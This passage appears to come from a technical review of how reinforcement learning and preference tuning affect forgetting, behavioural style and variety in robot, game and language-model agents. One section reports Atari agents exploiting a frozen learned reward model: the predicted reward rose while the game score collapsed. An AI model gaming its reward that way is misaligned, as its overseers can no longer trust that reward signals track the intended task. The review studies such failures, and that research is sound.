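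Low rank doesn't seem to be the reason adapters limit forgetting. When Hu and colleagues raised the adapters' rank from 32 to 512, forgetting was still only 0.6 points. The resulting weight changes had an average effective rank of 303 per layer, close to the 325 for training all the weights. But they were much smaller, with a nuclear norm (a measure of a matrix's total size) of 0.42, compared with 4.31 for full training. Full training also changed some layers much more than others, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this overwrote what those layers had learned.

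One proposed explanation is that large models forget little because they have so many weights. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√d, so an update for one task should barely affect another. But the overlap is already about 0.0003 for the small network, which has 12 million weights. If updates behaved like random directions, the small network would also have forgotten little.

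Hu and colleagues also measured the interference more directly, with

E = Σ fᵢgᵢ² / Σ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the new task's gradient for weight i and fᵢ is a measure of how sensitive the earlier tasks are to that weight. E was 0.16 for the small network and 0.02 for the VLA, so the new task's updates affected the VLA's sensitive weights less. The comparison is only approximate, because they scaled the sensitivities in each network by that network's largest value.

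Large-scale pretraining didn't prevent forgetting when VLAs learned by imitation. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the VLAs π₀ and GR00T N1.5 on demonstrations of one task after another. On LIBERO-Object, forgetting reached 70 points for π₀ and 75 for GR00T. Mixing in stored samples from earlier tasks, known as replay, reduced it to about zero for both. The loss without replay was partly superficial, because a few steps of retraining restored performance on the old tasks.

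### Why learning from its own attempts helps

Language models show the same contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They compared SFT with GRPO, which used a success-or-failure reward and no anchor. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and following instructions.

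A method can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so the researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with SFT at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while leaving scores on other tasks nearly unchanged. Models trained with SFT lost more of their earlier ability as they improved, most sharply in mathematics. The researchers found the same contrast in OpenVLA, a robot model that they trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

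To find a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough that they could repeat the training hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to label pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. A picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

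Suppose the network starts by giving even labels a total probability of 80% for that picture, including 5% for the label 0. It could reach perfect accuracy by scaling up the probabilities of all the even labels in proportion until they total 100%. The KL divergence from the starting policy, in the direction used for most anchors, would then be ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If SFT instead teaches it to call every even digit 0, accuracy is also perfect, but the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0.

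The researchers found that the divergence on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. A single curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71. These figures use the divergence with the starting policy first, KL(π₀ ‖ π), but in the small network the opposite direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how the researchers measured it. This is a reason to doubt that the larger weight changes alone explain the forgetting when Hu and colleagues trained without adapters.

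If forgetting depends on divergence from the starting policy, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its examples stay close to that policy. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each digit, the perfectly accurate set of label probabilities closest to the network's own. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. The damage therefore depends on how far the examples pull the policy from its starting point, not on imitation itself.

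Ideal examples are much harder to calculate for a language model, which can write a correct answer in countless ways. On-policy learning approximates them, because the model produces the answers itself.

### Own answers or wrong answers?

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by learning from failed attempts. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but attributed it to these negative examples.

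Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two explanations by training a language model on the chemistry questions in four ways:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Stored data | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and trains it only on the correct ones. It preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. This supports the view that training on the model's own answers matters more than training on wrong ones.

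The mathematics of policy gradients would predict the similarity of the two on-policy methods. If two of eight sampled answers are correct, GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.25 from each answer's reward, so correct answers count as +0.75 and wrong ones as −0.25 before rescaling. When the answers come from the current policy, subtracting an average makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their expected direction. Raising the probability of correct answers already lowers that of wrong ones, since the probabilities must add up to one.

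The four-way test covered only one task and one model, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. On instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with SFT and learned the new task at least as well. The paper attributes the difference to on-policy data rather than to an anchor or the way the algorithm compares rewards with an average. It also finds that approximately on-policy data, which take less compute to produce, may be enough.

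The paper's theoretical model treats a language model as a mixture of two distributions, one for prior knowledge and one for the new task. On-policy learning tends to concentrate on particular good answers, so it can improve the new-task distribution without disturbing the prior knowledge. SFT, by contrast, has to cover all the examples it receives.

### Why the game agents forgot anyway

These experiments isolate on-policy learning more clearly than any other factor, but it can't explain why VLAs forget less than game agents. The Minecraft and NetHack agents also learned from their own actions, and they forgot badly.

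On-policy learning favors a good policy close to the starting one, but the closest good policy may still be far away. Raising success from 57% to 81%, as on libero-spatial, requires a divergence of at least 0.13 over an entire episode. In the apple-fetching model from earlier work on forgetting, raising the agent's probability of stepping right from 0.7% to 95% requires a divergence of about 4.5 at every step. The VLAs could already do more than half of what they were rewarded for, while the Minecraft agent had to learn a long sequence that its starting policy never completed. A larger required change would explain some of the extra forgetting, but the game and robot studies didn't measure divergence in directly comparable ways.

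Broad pretraining is another plausible reason. The Minecraft and NetHack agents each learned from many demonstrations of a single game, while VLAs also learn from text, everyday images and data from many kinds of robot. This may let VLAs adapt to a new task with small changes to general skills, whereas a narrower network has to alter the features it uses for everything.

Liu and colleagues provide the best test of pretraining, because they compared versions of π₀ with the same architecture. With 1,000 stored samples per earlier task, the pretrained version and one trained from scratch both avoided forgetting, although the pretrained version succeeded much more often. With ten samples per task, both forgot, but the pretrained version forgot less. Pretraining seems to reduce forgetting most when few samples from earlier tasks are stored. All these runs used imitation, however, so they don't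 show how much pretraining helps during reinforcement learning.

Making a model larger without broadening its pretraining may not reduce forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry training with 3-, 7- and 14-billion-weight models, SFT caused the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in all three. Hu and colleagues' comparison with a small network doesn't show whether size alone reduces forgetting in reinforcement learning, because that network differed from the VLA in architecture and pretraining as well as size.

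The share of weights that training can change doesn't explain the difference by itself. DECKARD also trained only small adapters, yet an anchor still mattered. Shenfeld and colleagues' language models forgot little under reinforcement learning despite full-rank weight changes, which small adapters can't produce. Adapters made a large difference for Hu and colleagues, but this may be because they kept updates small at a learning rate that was too high for full training.

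Long training gives small changes more time to add up. The Minecraft agent trained for 1.3 million episodes of up to 12,000 actions each, or as many as 16 billion actions. Hu and colleagues' five libero-spatial tasks took at most 26 million. But short training doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, because their small network lost its skills in the same number of episodes. The VLA also retained its skills over the 30-task sequence. The number of updates may matter more than the number of actions. The small robot arm lost its final skill within 100,000 steps, but it was trained with an off-policy algorithm, which often updates the network about once per step. Hu and colleagues combined thousands of samples in each update, so their model could take many more steps with far fewer updates.

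Long episodes clearly contributed to forgetting in the small robot arm, because the agent could not practice later situations until it had mastered the earlier ones. But lack of practice is not enough to cause forgetting in VLAs. While Hu and colleagues trained a model on one bowl task, it never encountered the other tasks, yet its success on tasks outside the training sequence rose.

The robot tasks were more closely related than the stages of a game, which probably helped. Grasping a bowl on a cookie box uses most of the same skills as grasping one on a stove. The written instruction also gives a VLA a clear signal of its task. In the apple-fetching model, a stronger signal separating the outward and return trips reduced interference, and an instruction may do the same for a robot.

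Each robot task also began in its own scene, and the model could already do it some of the time. If training had slightly weakened a later skill, the model could have started relearning it as soon as training on that task began. The game agents first had to get through every earlier part of the game. A more direct comparison would give a VLA a single long episode that begins with a step it can't yet do and continues with steps it can, as in the small arm's nail and wall example. Hu and colleagues deliberately left out tasks with almost no initial success, so their experiments don't include this case.

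## Does reinforcement learning change how a robot does its task?

A robot can keep a high success rate while changing how it moves. A test that counts only successes gives the same score to a robot that lifts a can into place beside a pot and one that shoves it there. People who demonstrate a task also pass on habits that the score doesn't measure, such as how to hold a tool or which way to go around an obstacle. To find out whether reinforcement learning preserves these habits, researchers have to examine the movements as well as the results.

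### Human-like movement in a simulated hand

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. They compared reinforcement learning from scratch with a method that used 25 demonstrations per task. People demonstrated three of the tasks in virtual reality, wearing a glove that recorded their finger movements. Turning a pen was too hard for people to demonstrate without a sense of touch, so those demonstrations came from a policy trained earlier by reinforcement learning.

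Without demonstrations, the hand learned most of the tasks only when the researchers added rewards for partial progress, and its movements were erratic. It gripped the hammer strangely, twisted its wrist to unlatch the door, and picked up the ball with one finger in a position the researchers called "socially unacceptable". With demonstrations, it moved much more like a person and coped better with objects of unfamiliar size and weight. It also learned faster, reaching 90% success at moving the ball after about 6 hours of simulated practice, compared with 98 hours without demonstrations.

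The cloned starting policy can't account for all of this, because it usually failed. It often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The researchers therefore kept training the hand on the demonstrated actions during reinforcement learning, much as in replay. The weight on this extra training shrank by 5% per iteration, and was down to between 6% and 12% of its initial value by the time the hand reached 90% success on the three tasks that people had demonstrated. A follow-up, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reports that in simulation the method outperformed the demonstrations while keeping their style.

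Rajeswaran and colleagues judged naturalness from images and video because they had no good way to measure it. They also didn't compare the style of hands trained with and without the fading extra term, so the cloned start and the continued imitation may both have contributed to the human style. The results don't show whether that style would last through much longer training after the extra term had faded.

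### Shorter routes

Reinforcement learning can also make a robot faster. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small VLA on ten simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations per task from a hand-written program. Imitation alone gave an average success rate of 70%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 93%. The average length of the fastest tenth of attempts fell from 67 steps to 42. Imitating 100 demonstrations per task instead of ten raised success to 89%, but the fastest attempts still took 66 steps, so more imitation made the robot more reliable but left it at the program's pace.

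Reinforcement learning also changed the arm's route. To open a window, the imitation policy raised the arm, lowered it again and then pushed forward. After reinforcement learning, the arm went straight to the handle. To close a drawer, the imitation policy first found the handle, while the tuned policy simply pushed the drawer shut. Its fastest attempts took 18 steps, down from 78.

Two features of the training favored speed. Rewards were discounted, so a later success counted for less. The policy also imitated its own successful attempts during reinforcement learning, but only those that took no longer than the longest original demonstration. When Wang and colleagues had the policy imitate only the original demonstrations, reinforcement learning hardly improved it on a pushing task. Continued imitation can preserve a demonstrated style, but it can also hold back a policy that has found a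 better way to do the task.

### Pushing where the demonstrations grasped

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) reports a larger change, in which a robot adopted a strategy that its demonstrations didn't contain. The model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, controlled two simulated arms. In demonstrations of moving a can next to a pot, the robot always grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, it pushed the can across the table instead. It did the same in a task that required placing one object beside another. The paper calls this behavior "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

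The reward allowed this because it depended only on where the object ended up. The paper shows pushing in example episodes but doesn't report how often it happened. Success at moving the can rose from 28% to 61%, so the robot succeeded by pushing in at most 61% of attempts, and possibly far fewer.

On-policy learning can reinforce pushing only if the policy already pushes sometimes, perhaps by accident when the gripper misses the can. Training made such accidents more likely by sampling actions at a temperature of 1.6, which raises the odds between any two actions to the power 1/1.6. If there were only two possible actions, one with a probability of 1% would be sampled 5.4% of the time. The developers also left out the KL anchor, partly because it might limit exploration. Pushing may not have been entirely new to the model either, since its pretraining may have included it.

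A successful push and a successful grasp earn the same reward, but reinforcement learning could still favor pushing if it fails less often. Pushing doesn't require closing the gripper around the can, a step where a small error can ruin the attempt. Speed may also have helped, even though the reward had no term for it. Slow attempts can run out of time, and the training objective averages each attempt's update over its length, so each action in a 100-step success counts twice as much as each action in a 200-step success.

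The robot still needed the demonstrations of grasping. Across five tasks, including moving the can, the model's success rate without task demonstrations was 0% both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised average success from 7% to 25%, and with 1,000 it raised it from 28% to 50%. Imitation seems to have brought the arm close enough to the objects that it could move them in other ways.

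### Several ways to do the same task

Demonstrators often solve a task in different ways. If half of them steer a robot to the left of a post and half to the right, a policy that predicts the average of their actions would drive the robot into the post. Diffusion and flow policies avoid this by turning random noise into an action in several small steps.

Chen and colleagues give the rule for a flow policy. If A is the unfinished action, o is what the robot observes and v is the direction that the network has learned, each step replaces A with

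A + v(A, o) · δ,

where δ is the size of the step. In a simplified version of the post example, let −1 mean left and +1 mean right. If the noise happens to be −0.5 and the network gives v = −0.5, ten steps of size 0.1 bring the action to −1. Starting from +0.5, with v = +0.5, the action ends at +1. Half of all random draws are negative, so the robot goes left about half the time. The observation and the network are the same in both cases, and only the noise determines the route.

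A reward for success does not encourage the policy to keep using both routes. If going left succeeds 90% of the time and going right 80%, the best policy without an anchor always goes left. With an anchor of β = 0.1 and an even split to start, the odds formula gives a best policy that goes left 73% of the time and right 27%. Even if the routes are equally reliable, ordinary policy gradient tends to favor the one the policy already takes more often.

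Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, measured how many routes a robot arm could still follow reliably after reinforcement learning. In a simulated task called Avoid, the arm can take any of 24 routes past obstacles. The imitation policy succeeded in 94% of attempts and was reliable on 20 of the routes (succeeding at least 80% of the time). When the researchers used PPO to adjust the policy's own weights, success rose to 100%, but the number of reliable routes fell to about six. In a second version of this training, only one remained. The researchers think the reward favored shorter routes. Tencent's StarCraft agents similarly used fewer kinds of unit as they grew stronger.

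### Leaving the imitation policy frozen

Developers can avoid changing the imitation policy at all. They freeze its weights and train a second, smaller network to influence what it does.

One design, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), trains this network to choose the noise (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025, *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*). In the post example, the new network could learn to supply negative noise whenever the left side is safer. DSRL only needs to give the large policy noise and see the resulting action, so it doesn't need access to the policy's weights. On real robots, it raised success from 20% to 90% in some cases, with fewer than 50 episodes of practice. It also improved the VLA π₀.

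Choosing the noise can't help if the frozen policy produces the same bad action whatever the noise. Freezing the weights also doesn't guarantee demonstrated behavior. The policy learned to handle random noise from a particular distribution, and noise that is unusual for that distribution may produce actions that no demonstrator would take. In large VLAs, the noise contains separate numbers for every action in a planned sequence. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), DSRL fails when it has to choose all of them, so in practice it repeats the same noise across the sequence. The paper proposes using a single noise vector in every situation instead. This needs no second network, but if the rest of the process is deterministic, the robot will always respond to the same observation in the same way.

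The other design adds a small learned correction to each action. If the frozen policy moves the hand 5 centimeters to the left and the correction can't exceed 1 centimeter, the hand moves between 4 and 6 centimeters to the left. This design works well when the demonstrated approach is right but imprecise, but it can't replace a leftward movement like this one with a rightward one in a single step.

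Both designs can still lose variety. Longhini and colleagues compared them with direct tuning by counting the ways of doing each task that were reliable afterward:

| Task | Possible ways | Direct tuning | Small corrections | Chosen noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lift | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Avoid | 24 | 6.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Four-legged walking | 4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Kitchen tasks in any order | 24 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

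The numbers are averages over three runs. Avoid was the only one of these tasks in which the imitation policy had any reliable ways of succeeding before reinforcement learning. In Lift, for example, it tried both ways about equally often but succeeded only 14% of the time. Small corrections raised success to 100% but eliminated one of the ways. Choosing the noise kept both in nearly equal use but raised success to only 78%, so neither was consistently reliable.

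Small corrections left only one route in Avoid. Even when each correction is limited in size, they can add up to a large movement. Fifty corrections of 1 centimeter in the same direction can move the hand half a meter. A nudge near the start may also be enough to make the frozen policy continue along a different route.

More variety also survives when the reward fits the demonstrations more closely. In a simple navigation test, demonstrators had gone to four goals around a center point. When the researchers rotated the rewarded locations by 22.5 degrees, small corrections kept all four destinations, while direct tuning kept 2.3 on average. At 45 degrees, small corrections kept 2 and direct tuning kept 1.7.

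Freezing the large policy preserves its ability to use the other routes, even though the robot no longer tends to use them. If developers remove the second network and go back to random noise, they recover the original policy with all its variety. This protection ends if they later train the large policy on the improved behavior. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), for example, uses learned corrections to generate data for tuning the VLA itself. Its reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so every way of succeeding gets equal credit.

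### Rewarding variety

Longhini and colleagues tried to keep more of the variety by paying for it. They gave the policy an extra input, a code z, and trained another network to guess the code from the situations the robot reached. The policy earned a bonus proportional to

ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

where q is the probability that the guessing network gives the correct code in situation s, and p is the probability of picking that code at random. With four equally likely codes, a certain and correct guess is worth ln 4, or about 1.39. If all the codes lead to the same route, the network can only guess at random and the bonus is zero. Training began with the bonus alone, so that the codes could separate the existing routes before the task reward began to favor some of them.

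In Avoid, the bonus raised the number of reliable routes from 1 to 7.3 for small corrections, from 2 to 10 for chosen noise, and from 6.3 to 9.7 for direct tuning, which is still at most half of the original 20. The bonus usually lowered success only slightly. In the kitchen task, however, it raised the number of reliable orders for chosen noise from 1 to 2.3 but lowered success from 99% to 82%.

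Adding randomness didn't have the same effect. With chosen noise, the walking robot reliably reached only one of its four goals. Neither a bonus for varied actions nor one for unfamiliar situations changed that number, but the bonus based on codes raised it to 3.7. A robot can vary its individual movements and still end up in the same place, so a bonus has to distinguish whole routes to preserve them.

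### Changing habits on real robots

Most of these results come from simulation. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning on real two-armed robots owned by the company Physical Intelligence. The robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso, and each task took 5 to 15 minutes. They lost one point for every time step and received a large penalty for failure, so completing a task faster earned a higher reward.

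The method, called RECAP, changes the policy through a form of selective imitation. A separate network predicts, at each moment, how much longer the task will take. Actions that lead to faster progress than expected are labeled "Advantage: positive", and the rest "Advantage: negative". The VLA learns to imitate all the recorded actions together with their labels. When the robot performs the task, it always receives the positive label.

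Suppose robots fold a sleeve directly in 20% of the recordings and fumble with it first in the other 80%. If 90% of the direct folds and 10% of the fumbled ones have positive labels, then 69% of the positively labeled actions are direct folds. A policy that has learned the labels well will fold directly 69% of the time instead of 20%. The recordings include the original demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took over when something went wrong. Corrections always count as positive, so they keep adding human behavior for the robot to imitate.

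Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on espresso and the more varied laundry task, and cut failures by about half. Fewer failures can't easily explain so large a gain. Halving failures from 20% to 10%, for example, would produce only an eighth more successes from the same number of attempts. Much of the remaining gain probably came from faster work. The evidence is clearer for folding T-shirts and shorts, where success was already near its maximum after imitation, but the robots still completed considerably more folds per hour after RECAP.

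The researchers also tried to change one specific habit. They laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of training with 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The training used only the robot's own attempts and a judgment of each result, without human corrections. A habit that remains after imitation learning can therefore disappear quickly if it lowers the reward and the robot sometimes does the task correctly without help.

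In each round, Amin and colleagues started again from the pretrained model and trained it on all the data collected so far for the task, because they had found that continuing from the previous round's model could let behavior drift. They measured success and speed but not how the robots' movements differed from the demonstrations. RECAP relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions, so it may be less likely than SimpleVLA-RL's high-temperature training to find a strategy that no person has shown the robot.

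## What happens when agents trained on demonstrations are tuned on preferences?

Most of the agents described so far earned reward for winning a game or completing a task. Preference optimization can instead favor one demonstrated behavior over another even when both succeed. A few researchers have trained game agents and robots this way after teaching them to imitate people. Of the experiments on games and robots, theirs most closely resemble chatbot training.

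### The language-model recipe in a video game

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied every stage of chatbot training to an agent for Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four Xbox game. Each player starts at one of four points on a small island and runs to one of three jump pads, which launch players onto different parts of the main island. People use all three pads. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the left pad, or one that always used the right pad.

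The first stage corresponds to a language model's pretraining. A network with 103 million weights learned to predict players' controller inputs from 9,875 hours of unfiltered recordings. In 1,000 test episodes, this base agent reached a pad 56% of the time and favored the middle one, as people do. Some failures may have come from the test conditions. The agent always played a character called Ninja, while the recordings covered thirteen characters, and it started each episode without the few seconds of earlier play it normally received as input.

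For supervised fine-tuning, the agent imitated 300 successful runs by Ninja players, 100 to each pad. It then reached a pad in 89% of episodes and used the three about equally. When it missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it could still turn around and try again, although none of the 300 runs showed this. An agent trained only on those runs kept running into the wall. The researchers noticed this difference while watching the agents and didn't count how often it happened.

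They then recorded 2,400 runs by the fine-tuned agent and used 1,000 of them to train a reward model. A program supplied the preferences by ranking runs to the chosen pad first, then runs to the other pads, then failures, with shorter runs ranked higher within each group. The 1,000 runs gave about 500,000 pairs to compare, but training on 100 of them was enough for the reward model to agree with the program on over 90% of comparisons between new runs. They built this reward model on the fine-tuned agent's own network.

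In the online stage, the agent played 9,600 episodes, about a day of play. The reward model scored each run as a whole, and the agent learned from these scores by plain policy gradient. Only the final layers of the network changed. Some agents first learned to imitate the 200 training runs that the reward model scored highest, a step Jelley and colleagues call preference fine-tuning.

| Stage | Reached any pad | Pads used |
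|---|---|---|
| General imitation | 56% | All three, most often the middle |
| Fine-tuning on 300 runs | 89% | All three about equally |
| All stages, left preferred | Nearly 100% | Almost always the left |
| All stages, right preferred | Nearly 100% | Almost always the right |

The agent almost stopped using two pads that had accounted for about 60% of its episodes. The reward model scored those pads below the preferred one, so this was not forgetting. The theory also predicts this result when training has no KL anchor. The researchers tried one and found it unnecessary, probably because they trained only the final layers.

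A strong anchor to the fine-tuned agent would have made it harder to get the agent to go left. Suppose the fine-tuned agent goes left 30% of the time, uses another pad 60% of the time and fails 10% of the time, and that these outcomes earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. With an anchor strength of β = 0.5, the optimal agent would go left 56% of the time, use another pad 41% of the time and fail about 2.5% of the time. With a weaker anchor of β = 0.1, it would go left 99% of the time.

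Putting back the old final layers would restore the use of all three pads. It is less clear whether the tuned agent itself kept the skill, because Jelley and colleagues didn't test how quickly an agent trained to go left could learn to go right.

### A preferred behavior that the agent seldom showed

Teaching the agent to go right was much harder. Without preference fine-tuning, it learned to reach the left pad consistently, but its success rate at reaching the right pad stalled at about 40%. This was because only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's runs to the right pad began at the two starting points on the right side of the island.

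If the agent went right in 30% of all episodes, it did so in only about 0.6% of those that began on the right side. At that rate, 4,800 episodes from those two points would produce about 29 successful runs for training to reinforce. An agent that always went right from the left side and never from the right side would succeed 50% of the time, so a 40% success rate suggests that training had mostly changed the agent's behavior from the left side.

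The agent used the three pads roughly equally, which had hidden this gap. Fine-tuning made its choice of pad more even but its routes less varied. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning and trained the base agent with the same reward models, it learned to go left and right about equally well, though more slowly and with lower final success. In a workshop version of the paper, Jelley and colleagues warn that every stage makes the agent more specialized and less diverse, which can make it more brittle.

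Preference fine-tuning solved the problem within the same day of training. This is a little surprising, because if the 200 selected runs followed the overall pattern, only about two of them began on the right side. The agent may have generalized from runs that began elsewhere.

The same imbalance skewed a weaker reward model, which used random features of the images instead of the agent's network. For the right pad, more comparisons made this model worse, until it agreed with the program only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give higher scores to short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began.

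### Exploiting a learned reward

The online stage in Bleeding Edge was short, and the better reward models were accurate. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that training against a learned reward can go badly wrong. Each agent first imitated a human expert at one of nine Atari games, then learned from a reward model trained on comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. The expert's actions stayed in the training data throughout, as in replay. In most runs, a program that knew the game score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run.

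In six of the nine games, combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation alone, even with the fewest comparisons. Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, the demonstrations hurt performance.

Tuning on preferences made play much worse in Private Eye unless the researchers added comparisons that automatically ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. These comparisons also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but they hurt in Breakout, where players knock down a wall of bricks with a ball. The Breakout expert hadn't used the strong tactic of tunneling through to the space behind the wall. Ranking the expert's clips higher seems to preserve the expert's habits, good or bad.

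Ibarz and colleagues tested the learned rewards by freezing the finished reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behavior that the reward model overrated. This exploitation didn't persist when the researchers kept collecting comparisons during training, because the judge could mark down an exploit soon after the agent began to use it. Jelley and colleagues also froze their reward model, but 600 updates on a ten-second task may have given the agent little opportunity to exploit it.

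Human judges caused a different problem by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped some agents in repetitive behavior that made no progress. Agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on the program's comparisons in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent in a simulated playroom that learned to move objects and answer questions by imitating people doing these tasks for each other. Other people then interacted with the agent, and raters marked videos of these sessions to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning with this model raised the agent's success above what imitation alone achieved, to 92% of the human level.

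### Robots that learn from ranked actions

Developers of vision-language-action models have begun to use DPO as well. In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had a robot model propose several short action sequences for the same situation and ranked them automatically. They scored each sequence by how close it would bring the scene to the goal, according to a world model, which is a network that predicts what the camera will see after the actions. They also scored how close the actions were to the demonstrated ones, and gave this half as much weight.

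Suppose one sequence ends 0.3 from the goal and differs from the demonstration by 0.2, while another ends 0.2 from the goal but differs from the demonstration by 0.6. The first scores −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 and the second scores −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, so the first ranks higher, although the second would rank higher if only distance from the goal counted.

The NORA model is a flow policy, so its probabilities are hard to calculate, and DPO used the network's prediction errors instead. It lowered the error on the preferred sequence relative to the error on the rejected one, with the starting policy's difference between the two errors as the baseline.

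Hung and colleagues tested several ways of ranking in SimplerEnv. The table gives success rates for the whole test and for Move Near, a task in which the robot must place one object near another while avoiding obstacles.

| Basis of the preferences | All tasks | Move Near |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| Final goal | 76.4% | 73.9% |
| Scene a few steps ahead | 78.7% | 81.8% |
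| Closeness to demonstrations | 81.2% | 86.0% |
| Final goal and closeness | 82.8% | 88.0% |

When the preferences depended only on the final goal, the robot got worse at Move Near. Hung and colleagues think ranking by the goal alone ignored the need to avoid obstacles, which the demonstrations had taught implicitly. If so, tuning weakened a useful habit that the preferences didn't reward. But the world model predicts distant scenes less reliably than near ones, and noisy rankings could have caused the same drop. Closeness to the demonstrations was the most useful single signal, so much of the gain seems to have come from imitating people more accurately.

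On a real robot arm, DPO raised success over thirteen tasks from 57% to 70%, with ten attempts at each. The arm also moved more smoothly and needed 7.0 action sequences on average to grasp an object, down from 9.7. Success on tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions rose from 46% to 62%. The overall gain is about 2.2 standard errors, but it comes from the best of three ranking methods, and the other two gave success rates of 62% and 58%.

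When the researchers varied the look of the simulated scenes, average success rose from 70.7% to 71.9% after DPO, but success at picking up a can fell from 95.0% to 92.6%. Each test used a model already fine-tuned for that robot or simulator, so the scores don't measure whether DPO damaged skills on other robots.

Other developers have based preferences on different criteria. *STARE-VLA* (2025) pairs successful attempts with failed ones and concentrates the updates on the stages of a task where the two differ most, so the easy stages change little. *VISTA* (2026) uses preferences to make a robot's actions depend more on its camera images, and *SmoothVLA* (2026) favors smooth movement.

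Preference pairs are harder to collect for robots than for chatbots because a robot that has knocked over a cup can't easily try again from the same position, while a language model can answer the same prompt twice. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) names such irreversible interactions as one of the main obstacles to using language-model methods on robots.

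Some methods are designed to protect the original behavior. *FDPP* (2025) trains a reward model on people's preferences and then tunes a cloned robot policy with reinforcement learning. It adds a KL anchor because the policy might otherwise forget the task it learned from demonstrations. In its tests, the policy adopted the preferred behavior and still performed the original task well. In Minecraft, *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) freezes the whole policy and uses preferences to adjust only a list of numbers that represents the goal. Tuning one task therefore can't damage the others, as with DECKARD's separate adapters.

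### Choosing among demonstrated behaviors

The Bleeding Edge experiment gives the clearest evidence that preferences can select one demonstrated behavior and nearly eliminate its alternatives. But it is a single experiment on a ten-second task, it tested only one habit, and a program generated the preferences. Those preferences were based explicitly on that habit, so the experiment can't show what happens to habits that the preferences don't address.

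The robot studies mostly measured success on the tasks used for tuning, or on close variants. Training on tasks in sequence, as Hu and colleagues did, would test retention better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on LIBERO in *Towards Long-Lived Robots* and reported a 22% gain in average success over supervised fine-tuning. But they used GRPO with a reward for matching demonstrated actions, so their result is stronger evidence for on-policy learning than for preference tuning.

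Researchers could use the game Bleeding Edge to test directly whether preference tuning changes habits that the preferences don't cover. Jelley and colleagues ended each episode at the jump pad, but the base agent had learned from recordings of whole matches. Researchers could train it to prefer the left pad, let it keep playing past that point, and check whether it still fights and moves around the main island as it did before.

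## Do behaviors set by instruction tuning survive preference optimization?

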